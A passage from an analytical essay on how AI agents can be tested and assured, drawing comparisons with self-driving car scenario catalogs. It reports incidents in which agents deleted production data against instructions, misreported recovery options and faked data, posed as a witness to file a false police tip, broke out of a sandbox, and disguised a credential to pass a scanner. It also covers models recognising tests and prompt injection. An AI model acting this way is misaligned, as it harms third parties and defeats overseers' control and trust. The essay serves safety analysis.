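A test of one agent can't reveal this effect, just as a test of one robotaxi at one dark traffic light could not reveal the shortage of remote assistants in San Francisco. Now that testers know of the effect, they could add scenarios with teammates. They would still have to decide how many teammates to include and what those teammates have done, and each choice multiplies the number of tests.

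It is also hard to list the kinds of misbehavior. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints from users about agents. Its automatic classifier has fourteen categories, and 43 percent of complaints received the label "other misalignment", some alongside a more specific one.

### Situations that a model makes up

Building a realistic copy of a bank or an email service for every test takes a lot of work. Ruan and colleagues avoided this with ToolEmu, a system introduced in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). When an agent called a tool, GPT-4 generated the reply the tool might have given. Testers could also instruct GPT-4 to steer events toward situations where the agent was likely to do harm. Another model then assessed from the record whether the agent had behaved safely.

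ToolEmu covered 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. According to its automatic judge, even the safest agent failed in 23.9 percent of the cases. When people checked the failures, they thought 68.8 percent could really happen. The rest, nearly a third, were false alarms, which matter much more when quoting a failure rate than when looking for faults.

Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, gives the model that invents the scenarios more freedom. A person writes a short instruction, such as to find out whether an agent will pay twice if the confirmation never arrives. A model called the auditor develops this into a full scenario, writes the user's messages and simulates the tools' responses. If the agent calls the payment tool, the auditor might reply that the connection timed out. If the agent then checks the account, the auditor has to invent a bank statement. The auditor can also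 go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then reads the whole exchange and scores it for traits such as deception.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions. In some cases, the agents tried to report their supposed employer for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the sea. A test author would be unlikely to list such a case. These attempts suggest that the models were reacting more to the style of the story than to any actual harm. Anthropic later released Bloom, which takes a description of one behavior and generates many situations to measure how often that behavior occurs. A second version of Petri added more instructions and a check for unrealistic situations.

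The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used Petri to test GPT-6 Astra before its release and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Several AI systems had recently attacked real targets when their only assignment was a cybersecurity test. AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same in a fully simulated world, where attacks would not endanger anyone. The model made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

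A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the best score on Gray Swan's test of cheating. The results are compatible because OpenAI may have improved the model in between, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block attacks. Still, they show that a good score on ordinary office tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave in cybersecurity work. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests.

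Developers of self-driving cars generate situations too. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* describes a generator that learns from recorded traffic and lets testers set how dangerous the scenario should be. In February 2026 Waymo presented a model that can produce camera and lidar data for events its cars have rarely encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. A simulator can calculate whether two cars touch, so no second model has to judge it, but generated images may still lack whatever confuses a real camera. Waymo had also used generated scenarios to prepare for freeways, but its cars still drove between the cones. Outsiders can't tell whether the generator never produced such a row of cones or produced one that the simulated car handled correctly.

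### Whether generation replaces the list

There is a good argument that a catalog is unnecessary if a model can invent endless situations. An agent's own actions change what happens next, and a fixed test can't prepare for all of them. GUI-Robust has nothing to show an agent that leaves the recorded path, whereas Petri's auditor can respond to whatever the agent does. One instruction can produce hundreds of situations with little effort, and engineers can save the ones that cause failures and run them again on the next version.

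In practice, however, generation usually starts from a list. Petri starts from 111 instructions, which resemble functional scenarios, the kind written only in words. The auditor fills in the details, but someone still has to decide what to test. AISI tested for attacks on outside targets because such attacks had already happened, and a year earlier an instruction to test for them might not have been on anyone's list.

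Testers could also have the auditor choose the topics, but the tests would then depend on what the auditor tends to generate. A language model asked for pedestrians that a car might fail to detect might well suggest a person in a dinosaur costume. It would be less likely to suggest a person in a yellow raincoat, which people don't find odd and which therefore seldom appears in stories about odd things. Agents and auditors are also often built on similar models trained on much of the same text, so the auditor may not generate the events that the agent handles badly.

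The Good-Turing rule can measure when a generator starts to run out of new types of events. If a generator has produced 10,000 events, and only 20 of them are of types that appeared once, the chance that its next event will be of a new type is about 0.2 percent. This estimate covers only events that the generator can produce, so even a chance of zero would give testers no information about events that it never produces.

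Generated tests, like a driving database that favors failures, can't establish how often an agent will fail in use, because an auditor that looks for problems will produce payment failures far more often than a real bank does.

Simulated situations can be unrealistic even when they cover the right topic. A real file system keeps every change, but a model simulating one may list a file that the agent deleted ten steps earlier. The agent may then fail because of a contradiction that would never occur outside the test, as in some of ToolEmu's false alarms. A simulated tool can also be easier to use than the real one. If an auditor has no information about the odd error codes of a particular railway's payment system, it will generate simpler ones, and the agent will pass a test that would have been harder on the real system. Connecting the agent to real software and injecting faults avoids these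 problems, but it takes more work and produces less varied tests.

The agent may also recognize that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models records from both tests and real use. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then, so they probably recognize tests more often now.

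Whether an agent can recognize a test matters more for some tests than others. An agent that recognizes an injected server error still has to handle it. Recognition is a much bigger problem in tests of whether an agent will cheat or attack somebody, because the agent may behave well only when it detects a test, or may treat a simulated attack as a harmless game. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. The fraud was discovered after researchers measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

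## Unforeseen events in real codebases and online services

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from a user's description. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was using the agent and had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. The agent deleted the live production database anyway. Anyone writing a scenario catalog could have listed this event in general terms. Nine months later, a different agent deleted another company's production database.

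### Two deletions

It is unclear why Replit's agent deleted the data. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's own explanation, that it had "panicked instead of thinking". But a language model asked to explain its actions will produce a plausible answer whether or not it is correct.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, its advice would have done more lasting damage than the deletion. The agent also made up data to cover up the error, according to *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

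Lemkin seems to have noticed quickly. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the event to 18 July, and the OECD's entry is dated 19 July. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was now automatically separating development databases from production ones, had improved rollback, and was developing a mode that lets the agent plan without touching live code.

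PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that its login credentials did not match. Instead of stopping to ask, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, that held the live database.

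In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that a single request deleted the database and the backups on the volume in nine seconds. The disruption lasted 30 hours, and some of PocketOS's customers can't operate without its software. Railway later helped recover the data, according to another report in the AI Incident Database (2026).

According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway did not ask for confirmation before carrying out the deletion, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. The agent's access also extended from staging into production.

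PocketOS might have passed a checklist based on Replit's first remedy, because it already had a separate staging environment. It also isn't obvious whose checklist that would have been, since Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the tool, Railway provided the cloud service and PocketOS set the task. Waymo can at least update all its cars when it learns something from one, whereas Replit could change only its own platform.

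### A false tip from a test

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved killings. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On a page about a real murder, the model filled in the form as if it were a witness and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the site contained no description of the killer.

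Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes the company acknowledging that it had not forbidden submitting forms in general. The five prohibitions are in effect a small catalog of things that could go wrong on a website. Whoever wrote them had considered the risks but left out false statements to people who might act on them.

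The tip did little harm because a filter marked it as spam and no investigator received it. Otherwise, it could have wasted detectives' time or directed them toward an innocent person.

Anthropic found similar unwanted submissions in two public evaluations and in internal use. It mostly attributed them to ambiguous instructions or to faults in the test setup that kept the model from using dummy forms. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a test model also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them.

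Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists three other kinds of behavior: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, reaching restricted data, and getting around a limit in a tool for reading web pages. Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning the model can't complete a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The PocketOS agent responded to its credential mismatch in much the same way.

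### Harm that nobody notices

Anthropic discovered the false tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a report on the little-known site Novaknown. The company told the police on 7 October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

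People soon notice a missing database because it interrupts their work, but they will find a false tip in a spam folder only if they search for it. Searchers tend to look for the kinds of event they already have in mind. Anthropic's reviews, for example, had concentrated on cybersecurity tests.

Even there, the first search missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, which found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The scan had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. In August, staff preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group, came across the missed ones, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged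 9.2 million, about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe. Anthropic considers the false tip less serious, so it does not contradict that result.

Anthropic has its models attempt each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, because their responses vary slightly and repeated runs help find rare behavior. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 1,000 on average, then 1,000 runs have a 63 percent chance of revealing it. If those runs take place on live websites, they are equally likely to cause the harm.

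Anthropic has since cut all its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it has confirmed that its monitoring works. It has moved some public tests offline and stopped running others, and it is changing training environments that rewarded its models for getting around obstacles. These changes make testing safer, but an offline copy of the web has fewer of the unusual pages that surprised the company. Anthropic also built a tool to detect and block such behavior. The tool blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is only weak evidence that it would block new kinds.

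### Few kinds of harm, many routes

Judging from these incidents, agents might seem able to do only a few kinds of harm, each by many routes. If so, developers could list the harms and stop worrying about the routes. The table shows how specific a catalog entry could plausibly have been before each incident.

| Incident | Entry that almost anyone could have written | Entry that a careful team might have written | Detail that would have been hard to foresee |
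| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | The agent deletes live data | The agent changes something during a freeze | It then gives wrong advice about recovery |
| PocketOS | The agent deletes live data | A task in staging affects production | A login problem leads it to delete a volume that also holds the backups |
| Philadelphia | The agent submits something false | The agent submits a real form during a test | It makes up a task for itself on a page about a murder and poses as a witness |

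Deletions support the idea quite well, since the cases have little in common except the result. The engineer Vanlightly recounts that a few days after the Replit incident, Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, deleted the files of someone who was just trying it out. Gray Swan's test of cheating includes an agent that deletes a file another team is using.

The number of routes to a single catalog entry grows quickly with the number of conditions involved. At PocketOS, the outcome depended on the obstacle the agent met, how it responded, what it could access, whether Railway asked for confirmation and where the backups were. If each of these five conditions had ten possible versions, there would be 100,000 routes, the same as the number of types of surprise in Koopman's second imaginary world.

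The claim that harms are few is weaker, because it depends on how broadly they are described. "Loses data" and "deceives somebody" are so broad that nearly any incident fits. Anthropic's five prohibitions were narrower, and a harm outside them occurred. A large share of the complaints collected in Reward Hacking in the Wild fell under "other misalignment", which also suggests that its fourteen categories were too few or badly chosen. Three cases that made the news can't settle the question. A fair test would be to publish a list of harms now and count how many of next year's incidents fit it without stretching the entries.

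Even a complete list of harms would help engineers prevent some harms more than others. Every route to a deleted database ends in a command that deletes something, so engineers can restrict that command or make it reversible without knowing the route. A false tip doesn't end in such a distinctive action. An agent submits a form the same way whether it is ordering a newsletter or reporting a murder, so a safeguard has to identify what the page is for to tell them apart. The entry "makes a false statement to someone who may act on it" identifies the harm, but engineers would still have to do most of the work of preventing it.

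### Turning an incident into a test

Since 2021, US carmakers and robotaxi companies have had to report crashes on public roads to NHTSA if a vehicle's automated system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. An engineer can often rebuild such a crash as a concrete scenario, with speeds and positions, and then widen those values into ranges. The order doesn't cover incidents without a crash, so NHTSA learned from the media about a Waymo car that drove around a school bus in Atlanta without hitting anyone.

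It's unclear what the equivalent of a crash would be for a software agent. The false tip broke nothing and cost nobody money. The public records therefore consist mainly of incidents that someone chose to publish or that journalists found interesting. The AI Incident Database numbered the Replit deletion 1152 and the PocketOS deletion 1469. If it numbers incidents roughly in order, it added about 300 in nine months, across all kinds of AI.

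The entries also contain errors. The OECD's AI-written summary of the Replit case mentions "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. A tester who relied on it would miss the most interesting test the incident suggests, which is whether an agent gives correct advice on undoing its own mistake. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also reports significant data loss but omits the later recovery. One of the press reports in the AI Incident Database dates the PocketOS deletion to Friday, 25 April, which was a Saturday. Crane wrote on the 25th that it happened "yesterday", so the correct date is the 24th.

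These databases are still a good source of ideas for tests. A tester can take the outline of the PocketOS case and build a similar scenario with a simulated cloud service. To reproduce the original, they would also need the agent's instructions, its permissions and a log of its steps. The companies involved hold most of that information.

Anthropic's report on the false tip is much more useful in this respect because it gives the prohibitions and the text of the tip, so other developers could test their own models with similar instructions. For the other cases, the company withheld some details and the names of the organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Carmakers rarely face this problem, since a precise description of a cut-in doesn't help anyone attack a system.

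Voluntary disclosure also penalizes the companies that search hardest for incidents. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts will probably find something embarrassing, while one that searches none can truthfully say it knows of no incidents. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor way to compare developers.

### Duties to report in 2026

Anthropic's disclosures led the White House to require AI companies to report and fix such incidents, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, issued the requirement on 9 October and called the process "not optional" and a national security obligation. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes this first action to the visa applications. A week later, the force warned that "a failure to take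 responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The October statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. Carmakers, by contrast, face fines if they fail to report a safety defect. Outsiders learned from Waymo's recall notice why its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

Since January 2026, California has also required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Both laws mainly cover much graver events, such as deaths, and would probably not apply to a tip that ended up in a spam folder. It is doubtful that any of these rules would have produced a report on the PocketOS deletion, which the public learned about because the customer who lost the data wrote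 about it.

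## Whether software situations can be described like driving scenarios

Two engineers who each turn the PocketOS deletion into a test may describe it so differently that neither can use the other's version. Car engineers had the same problem with traffic, and PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving, gave them a six-layer model for describing a scene in a fixed order. Layer 1 covers the geometry and surface of the road. Layer 2 adds road furniture and rules, such as barriers, signs and lane markings, and layer 3 adds temporary changes, such as roadworks. Layer 4 covers moving objects, mainly vehicles and people. Layer 5 covers weather and light, and layer 6 covers digital information, such as the warnings that vehicles send each other.

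*6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) adapts the model to cities. It moves signs and markings into layer 1, which leaves layer 2 for buildings, trees and street lamps. The paper compares the first three layers to the board of a game and layer 4 to the players on it. A tree standing beside the road belongs to layer 2, and one lying across the lane belongs to layer 3. A falling tree belongs to layer 4 because the first three layers hold only what stays the same throughout a scenario.

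### One entry for many roads

This separation makes entries reusable. An engineer can write a cut-in once, in layer 4, and run it on a straight road, a bend or a bridge, in sunshine or in fog. Likewise, a team that records one intersection on several days can describe the lanes and buildings once and change only the traffic.

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) uses the layers to generate tests for automated vehicles. It combines each of 21 behaviors, such as changing lanes, with a setting made up of one possible value for each of the six layers. In its worked example, the vehicle has to change lanes on a three-lane road, at night and in rain, while another vehicle that is 1.5 seconds from a collision enters the same lane.

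Reusing driving scenarios depends on roads being alike. Scholtes and colleagues don't explain what each sign means, because German traffic law and the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals already do. They also require a description that is the same for every observer, so they leave out the friction coefficient, which depends on the tire as well as the road. Shinde and colleagues put friction in layer 5 of the same model, so engineers who use the model can disagree about what belongs in it.

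The six layers sort the elements of a driving scenario, but someone still has to list those elements. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) describes the layers as a top-level structure and adds an ontology, a formal account of the things in traffic, their properties and their relations. A pedestrian in a yellow raincoat fits in Layer 4, for example, but an engineer could fill in that layer without thinking of the raincoat.

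### The same layers for booking a trip

A travel site has rough equivalents for all six layers. The numbers in the last column are illustrative.

| Layer on the road | Equivalent for an agent that books travel | Variants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Road geometry | Page structure: forms, menus, seat maps | 8 |
| 2. Road furniture and rules | Site rules: fare conditions, time limits, required documents | 10 |
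| 3. Temporary changes | A sale, maintenance, a trial of a new layout | 6 |
| 4. Moving objects | Other users: rival buyers, a colleague editing the same trip | 5 |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Network conditions: delays, lost connections | 6 |
| 6. Digital information | Accounts and data: logins, saved cards, existing bookings | 12 |

In one possible scenario, the agent has to move a train booking to a later departure. The page has a seat map, the fare allows one free change, and the site is testing a new layout. Another passenger takes the last window seat while the agent is choosing. The connection drops just after the agent confirms, and the account already holds a second booking for that day. An engineer at another company could build a test from this description, so the layers are at least useful for communication.

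Multiplying the variants gives 172,800 settings, and combining these with five tasks, such as booking, changing and canceling, gives 864,000 scenarios. Running them all at one minute each on 100 copies of the site would take six days. If the unexpected event can happen at any of 15 steps, there are about 13 million scenarios, which would take 90 days.

Testers often reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of variants instead of every full combination. The variants in the six layers form 902 pairs, and perhaps as few as 120 well-chosen tests per task would cover them. A set that small could easily miss an event like the PocketOS deletion, which depended on five conditions at once.

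As with driving catalogs, the share of these scenarios that an agent passes would not show how often it fails in use, because some scenarios occur much more often than others. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 percent when nine-tenths of the test images are cats and 86 percent when nine-tenths are dogs.

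Some entries transfer between travel sites as easily as a cut-in transfers between roads. For example, a connection that drops after payment is worth testing on any site that takes money. The first two layers transfer badly because each company designs its own pages and sets its own rules. Shinde and colleagues found something similar in freight hubs, where trucks have to follow the facility's rules as well as traffic law, so requirements written for motorways and cities don't carry over directly.

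### Where the layers fail in a code repository

A code repository, which holds the files a team builds its software from, also seems to fit at first. Its folders and dependencies could be layer 1, its coding standards and permissions layer 2, and a code freeze layer 3. Other developers would be the moving objects, build servers the environment, and passwords and databases the digital information.

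The six-layer model assumes that its first two layers stay fixed during a scenario, but a coding agent's job is to change them. In one task, it may move files, replace a dependency and rewrite the tests that check its work. Farm machinery raised a milder version of this problem, because a combine harvester changes the field as it drives. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius et al., 2025) therefore adds a seventh layer for the work process. A similar layer for a coding agent could record which files it has changed and which tests it has run, but would not limit the number of possible edits.

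Distance is also a poor guide to what matters in a repository. Engineers describing a cut-in can usually ignore a car a kilometre away, but a changed line in a shared library can break a program that another team maintains and that the agent has never opened.

Some of the most important facts about a software situation may not be in the files. Scholtes and colleagues restrict their model to what is physically observable and exclude goals and norms, which works on roads because a closed lane normally has cones around it. The code freeze that Replit's agent violated was apparently just an instruction, so a description of the repository's contents would have been the same with or without it.

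### Khlaaf's proposal to limit the domain

The layers describe situations within an operational design domain, but someone still has to set the domain's limits. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general-purpose models have no such limits, and that this makes evaluating their safety intractable. Khlaaf published the paper when GPT-3 was still a leading example of these models, and posted it on arXiv in 2026.

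Khlaaf argues that a general model has too many applications, each with its own risks, for anyone to assess them all together. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf concludes that a general model needs a separate assessment for each intended use, because the same fault can have different causes and consequences. For example, a misread date might leave a traveler without a hotel room for a night or cause a patient to miss a dose of medicine.

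Khlaaf proposes five categories for describing the domain:

- the application, such as finance or health
- the users and other people involved
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system where a hazard arises, such as training data or an interface
- protected characteristics, such as age or disability
- the assets at risk, such as data or money

Assessors choose an application and then consider how the other categories interact. The top level of Khlaaf's lists alone has 8 groups of people, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which makes 6,384 combinations for a single application.

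Three worked examples differ in how easily they can be turned into tests. In the first, a skin cancer classifier misses cases in patients who are not white because its training data represented them poorly. A tester could check for this fairly directly by collecting images of different skin tones and comparing error rates. In the second, a calculation error passes an invalid speed limit to a self-driving car, which is a clear case for fault injection. The third is the distress of a worker who has to label hateful text, a real harm that no test of the model's behavior would detect.

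The categories work less well for the PocketOS deletion. Its entry would be roughly "commerce, end user, interface, no protected characteristic, data", which fits thousands of different events. A test needs details such as the failed login and the backups stored on the same volume. Those would go into a free-text field for the "trigger event", and the categories give an assessor little help in thinking of them. The categories therefore produce a list of hazards, from which engineers still have to develop scenarios.

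They draw more attention to people other than the user, whom the six layers treat mainly as obstacles or traffic. An assessor who went through them before the Philadelphia test might have asked whom a false statement could hurt. None of the listed roles clearly fits a detective who reads a tip, although Khlaaf encourages organizations to add their own categories.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a domain specifically for agents that use language models. It covers the physical surroundings, what the agent can perceive, the context, who has authorized what, and social norms. The paper's running example is a robot that brings water to people in their rooms. Authorization would matter at least as much for a booking agent, but something like page structure would have to replace geometry and obstacles.

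Khlaaf's argument is strongest for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, since that depends on what the system is for. It is weaker as an objection to general tests. The agents in WAREX that gave up when a page failed to load would have had the same trouble on a bank's website as on a shop's, so one test could find a fault that affects many applications. The argument is also hard to apply to an agent with a web browser, whose application can change during a task. For example, someone booking a flight may well ask the agent to fill in the visa form too.

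### What roads have in common and websites don't

The European Commission can write one cut-in formula for every motorway because braking works the same way on all of them, but clicking works less uniformly across websites. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that works from screenshots and came second in a contest to find information on live websites. On one site, it clicked the same dropdown menu nine times and gave up, because the browser drew the list of options outside the part of the page that the screenshots captured. Three mouse clicks on a frame embedded in another page did nothing, but one that a program sent directly worked. Some sites stored odd characters that only their own fonts displayed as digits. Browsers follow common standards and most clicks work, but each of these sites needs a catalog entry that would be useless for many others.

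In software, the rules vary as much as the mechanics. A red light means stop throughout a country, while a button labeled "Continue" may reserve a seat on one site and charge a card on another.

Websites also change faster than roads. Han developed the agent on 100 public tasks from WebRetriever, a benchmark from the same year. In about 13 of them, the reference answer no longer matched the live site or used a different definition, such as measuring global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. About 16 sites were unreachable from Han's network, possibly including some for the same tasks. Han counted outdated answers and differing definitions together, so these figures don't give a rate of change. Still, up to about 29 of the 100 tasks were unusable for one tester within months, and a catalog of intersections would be unlikely to become outdated that fast.

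Adversaries are a bigger problem online than on the road. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent will follow them. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark in which attacks on agents succeeded more than 84 percent of the time, although the newest models may resist better. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from its surroundings. An agent needs both, because an attacker can use it to harm someone else. An attacker can also put the same text on a thousand pages, whereas a vandal has to cover stop signs one at a time. If the catalog is published, the attacker can study it and choose something that isn't in it. Past frequencies, which the Good-Turing rule relies on, then poorly predict what the agent will encounter.

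Agents can also create unusual situations for themselves. Han's agent sometimes ended its replies with stray formatting markers, which the software then typed into search boxes, so the sites searched for the literal text and found nothing. Because the agent's earlier replies were part of its input, it repeated the mistake at every later step. This happened in 15 of 305 runs. Han could score 13 of these runs, and 12 of them failed. A car can also make its own situation worse, for example by stopping where it blocks traffic, but no catalog of websites would contain an event that started in the agent's own output.

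Finally, roads have a common measure of harm, since regulators can compare any two cars by deaths or injuries per mile. Khlaaf adapts a military scale with four grades of severity, from negligible loss to death or significant loss of a system, and combines it with how often the harm occurs. The PocketOS deletion might have received the top grade during the 30-hour disruption and a much lower one after Railway recovered the data. The false murder tip is even harder to grade, because its severity depends on what a detective would have done with it. Frequency is no easier to estimate, and Khlaaf's paper does not cover how to do so. An agent has no obvious equivalent of a mile, because a task may take one click or a whole day.

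### Why software may still be easier

Roads can be harder to catalog than these differences from software suggest. Scholtes and colleagues could not settle how long a "temporary" change lasts. They found German rules that used one day, three months and 180 days for different purposes, and advised deciding case by case. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, say that experts' descriptions of complex physical domains are often incomplete, and that some links between conditions, such as those that depend on the weather, are almost impossible to define in advance. They work with aircraft, and they derive the domain from recorded data instead.

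Software also has practical advantages over roads, including a complete log. In Han's first full run, the agent made 1,312 clicks on a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, and none landed to the right of pixel 1,440 or below pixel 810. A service between the agent and the model had been shrinking the screenshots, so every click landed at three quarters of its intended coordinates. The log made this fault clear, while no description of the websites would have revealed it. After the repair and some smaller changes, the agent solved 20 of 24 tasks instead of 8.

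Engineers can also replay the same recorded software events with only one thing changed, which nobody can do with real traffic. To check the repair for the stray markers, Han ran it on 7,705 recorded steps. It corrected all 551 faulty ones and left the other 7,154 unchanged. However, the replay could not show how the websites would have responded to the corrected text, and repeated runs on live sites still varied.

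Software is also easy to copy. A company can start 100 copies of its own booking system, let an agent delete the database in each one, and throw them all away. Each copy can be the same program the company really uses, whereas a driving simulator only approximates a street. This works much less well when the system belongs to someone else. For example, a company that sells a software agent for booking travel usually can't copy the railway's servers.

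The most important advantage is that engineers can decide what an agent is able to do. An early version of Han's agent could open any web address, and it did so 692 times in 70 tasks. Shortcuts the contest prohibited, such as search engines, produced 58 percent of its correct answers. Han removed the command for opening addresses, and the final version could not enter an address or run a script.

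A complete catalog is realistic if the software's interface is narrow enough. Suppose a tool can only cancel train tickets. There might be 5 booking states, 4 fares, 6 periods before departure, 3 payment methods, 3 permission levels and 4 connection outcomes. A single computer could test all 4,320 combinations in 72 minutes at one second each. The tool can reject any other input, but a car has to respond safely to a pedestrian even if its catalog doesn't cover that situation.

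Such a test covers the tool but not the agent's decision to use it. If two people have similar names, the agent might cancel the wrong traveler's ticket with a valid request, and the tool would work as tested.

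## What can be assured without a complete catalog

Engineers who can't list everything that might happen to a software agent can still limit what it is able to do, make its mistakes reversible, prove properties of the programs it uses, estimate how often it fails, or build an argument from all the evidence and keep monitoring the agent. Developers already use all five, usually several at once. Each depends on assumptions, some of which failed in 2026.

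### Limiting what an agent can do

A company can restrict an agent to approved websites, give it only the permissions its job requires, and have it work on a copy of a system instead of the live one. Engineers have to draw up the list of approved sites in advance, as they do a scenario catalog, but gaps in the list do less harm. An agent can still encounter a situation that was left out of the test catalog, but it can't open a site that was left off the approved list, so somebody has to add the site or do without it. Under Anthropic's five prohibitions before the false murder tip, by contrast, the model could do anything the prohibitions didn't mention.

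Narrow permissions can block a harm such as the PocketOS deletion no matter which steps lead to it. They also give a general-purpose model something like the limited domain that Khlaaf says such models lack.

But restrictions don't always hold. In the four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A month later, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*,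 frontier training now runs offline, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects a connection.

More persistent models are also better at finding the gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, it found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to a public code repository. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then made the submission. Earlier models had stopped at that point. In another case, a scanner blocked the model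 for using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and continued. A filter that checks one action at a time can miss this behavior because each step may look acceptable.

How much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the job. Han's web agent came second in its contest even without its command for opening web addresses. A coding agent without internet access can't download a library or look up its documentation, so an engineer has to supply both. Working on a copy of the live system limits the agent little, but the copy may lack the unusual records that real customers create, and someone still has to move the finished change into the live system.

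Testing also carries risks. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5, presumably to make the test more realistic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

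Blocking a dangerous action barely limits an agent that rarely needs it. A booking agent has no reason to delete a storage volume, so blocking that doesn't affect its work. Form submission is much harder to restrict, because a ban would have prevented the false tip but also stopped the agent from doing almost everything it is for.

### When stopping is safe and when it isn't

A self-driving car that can't handle a situation usually tries to stop in a safe place. It can't undo a collision, but a car stopped at the kerb is seldom a danger. Stopping isn't always safe, for example in a freeway lane or on the streets of San Francisco when the traffic lights failed. A software agent, by contrast, can undo many of its actions but can't always stop safely partway through a task.

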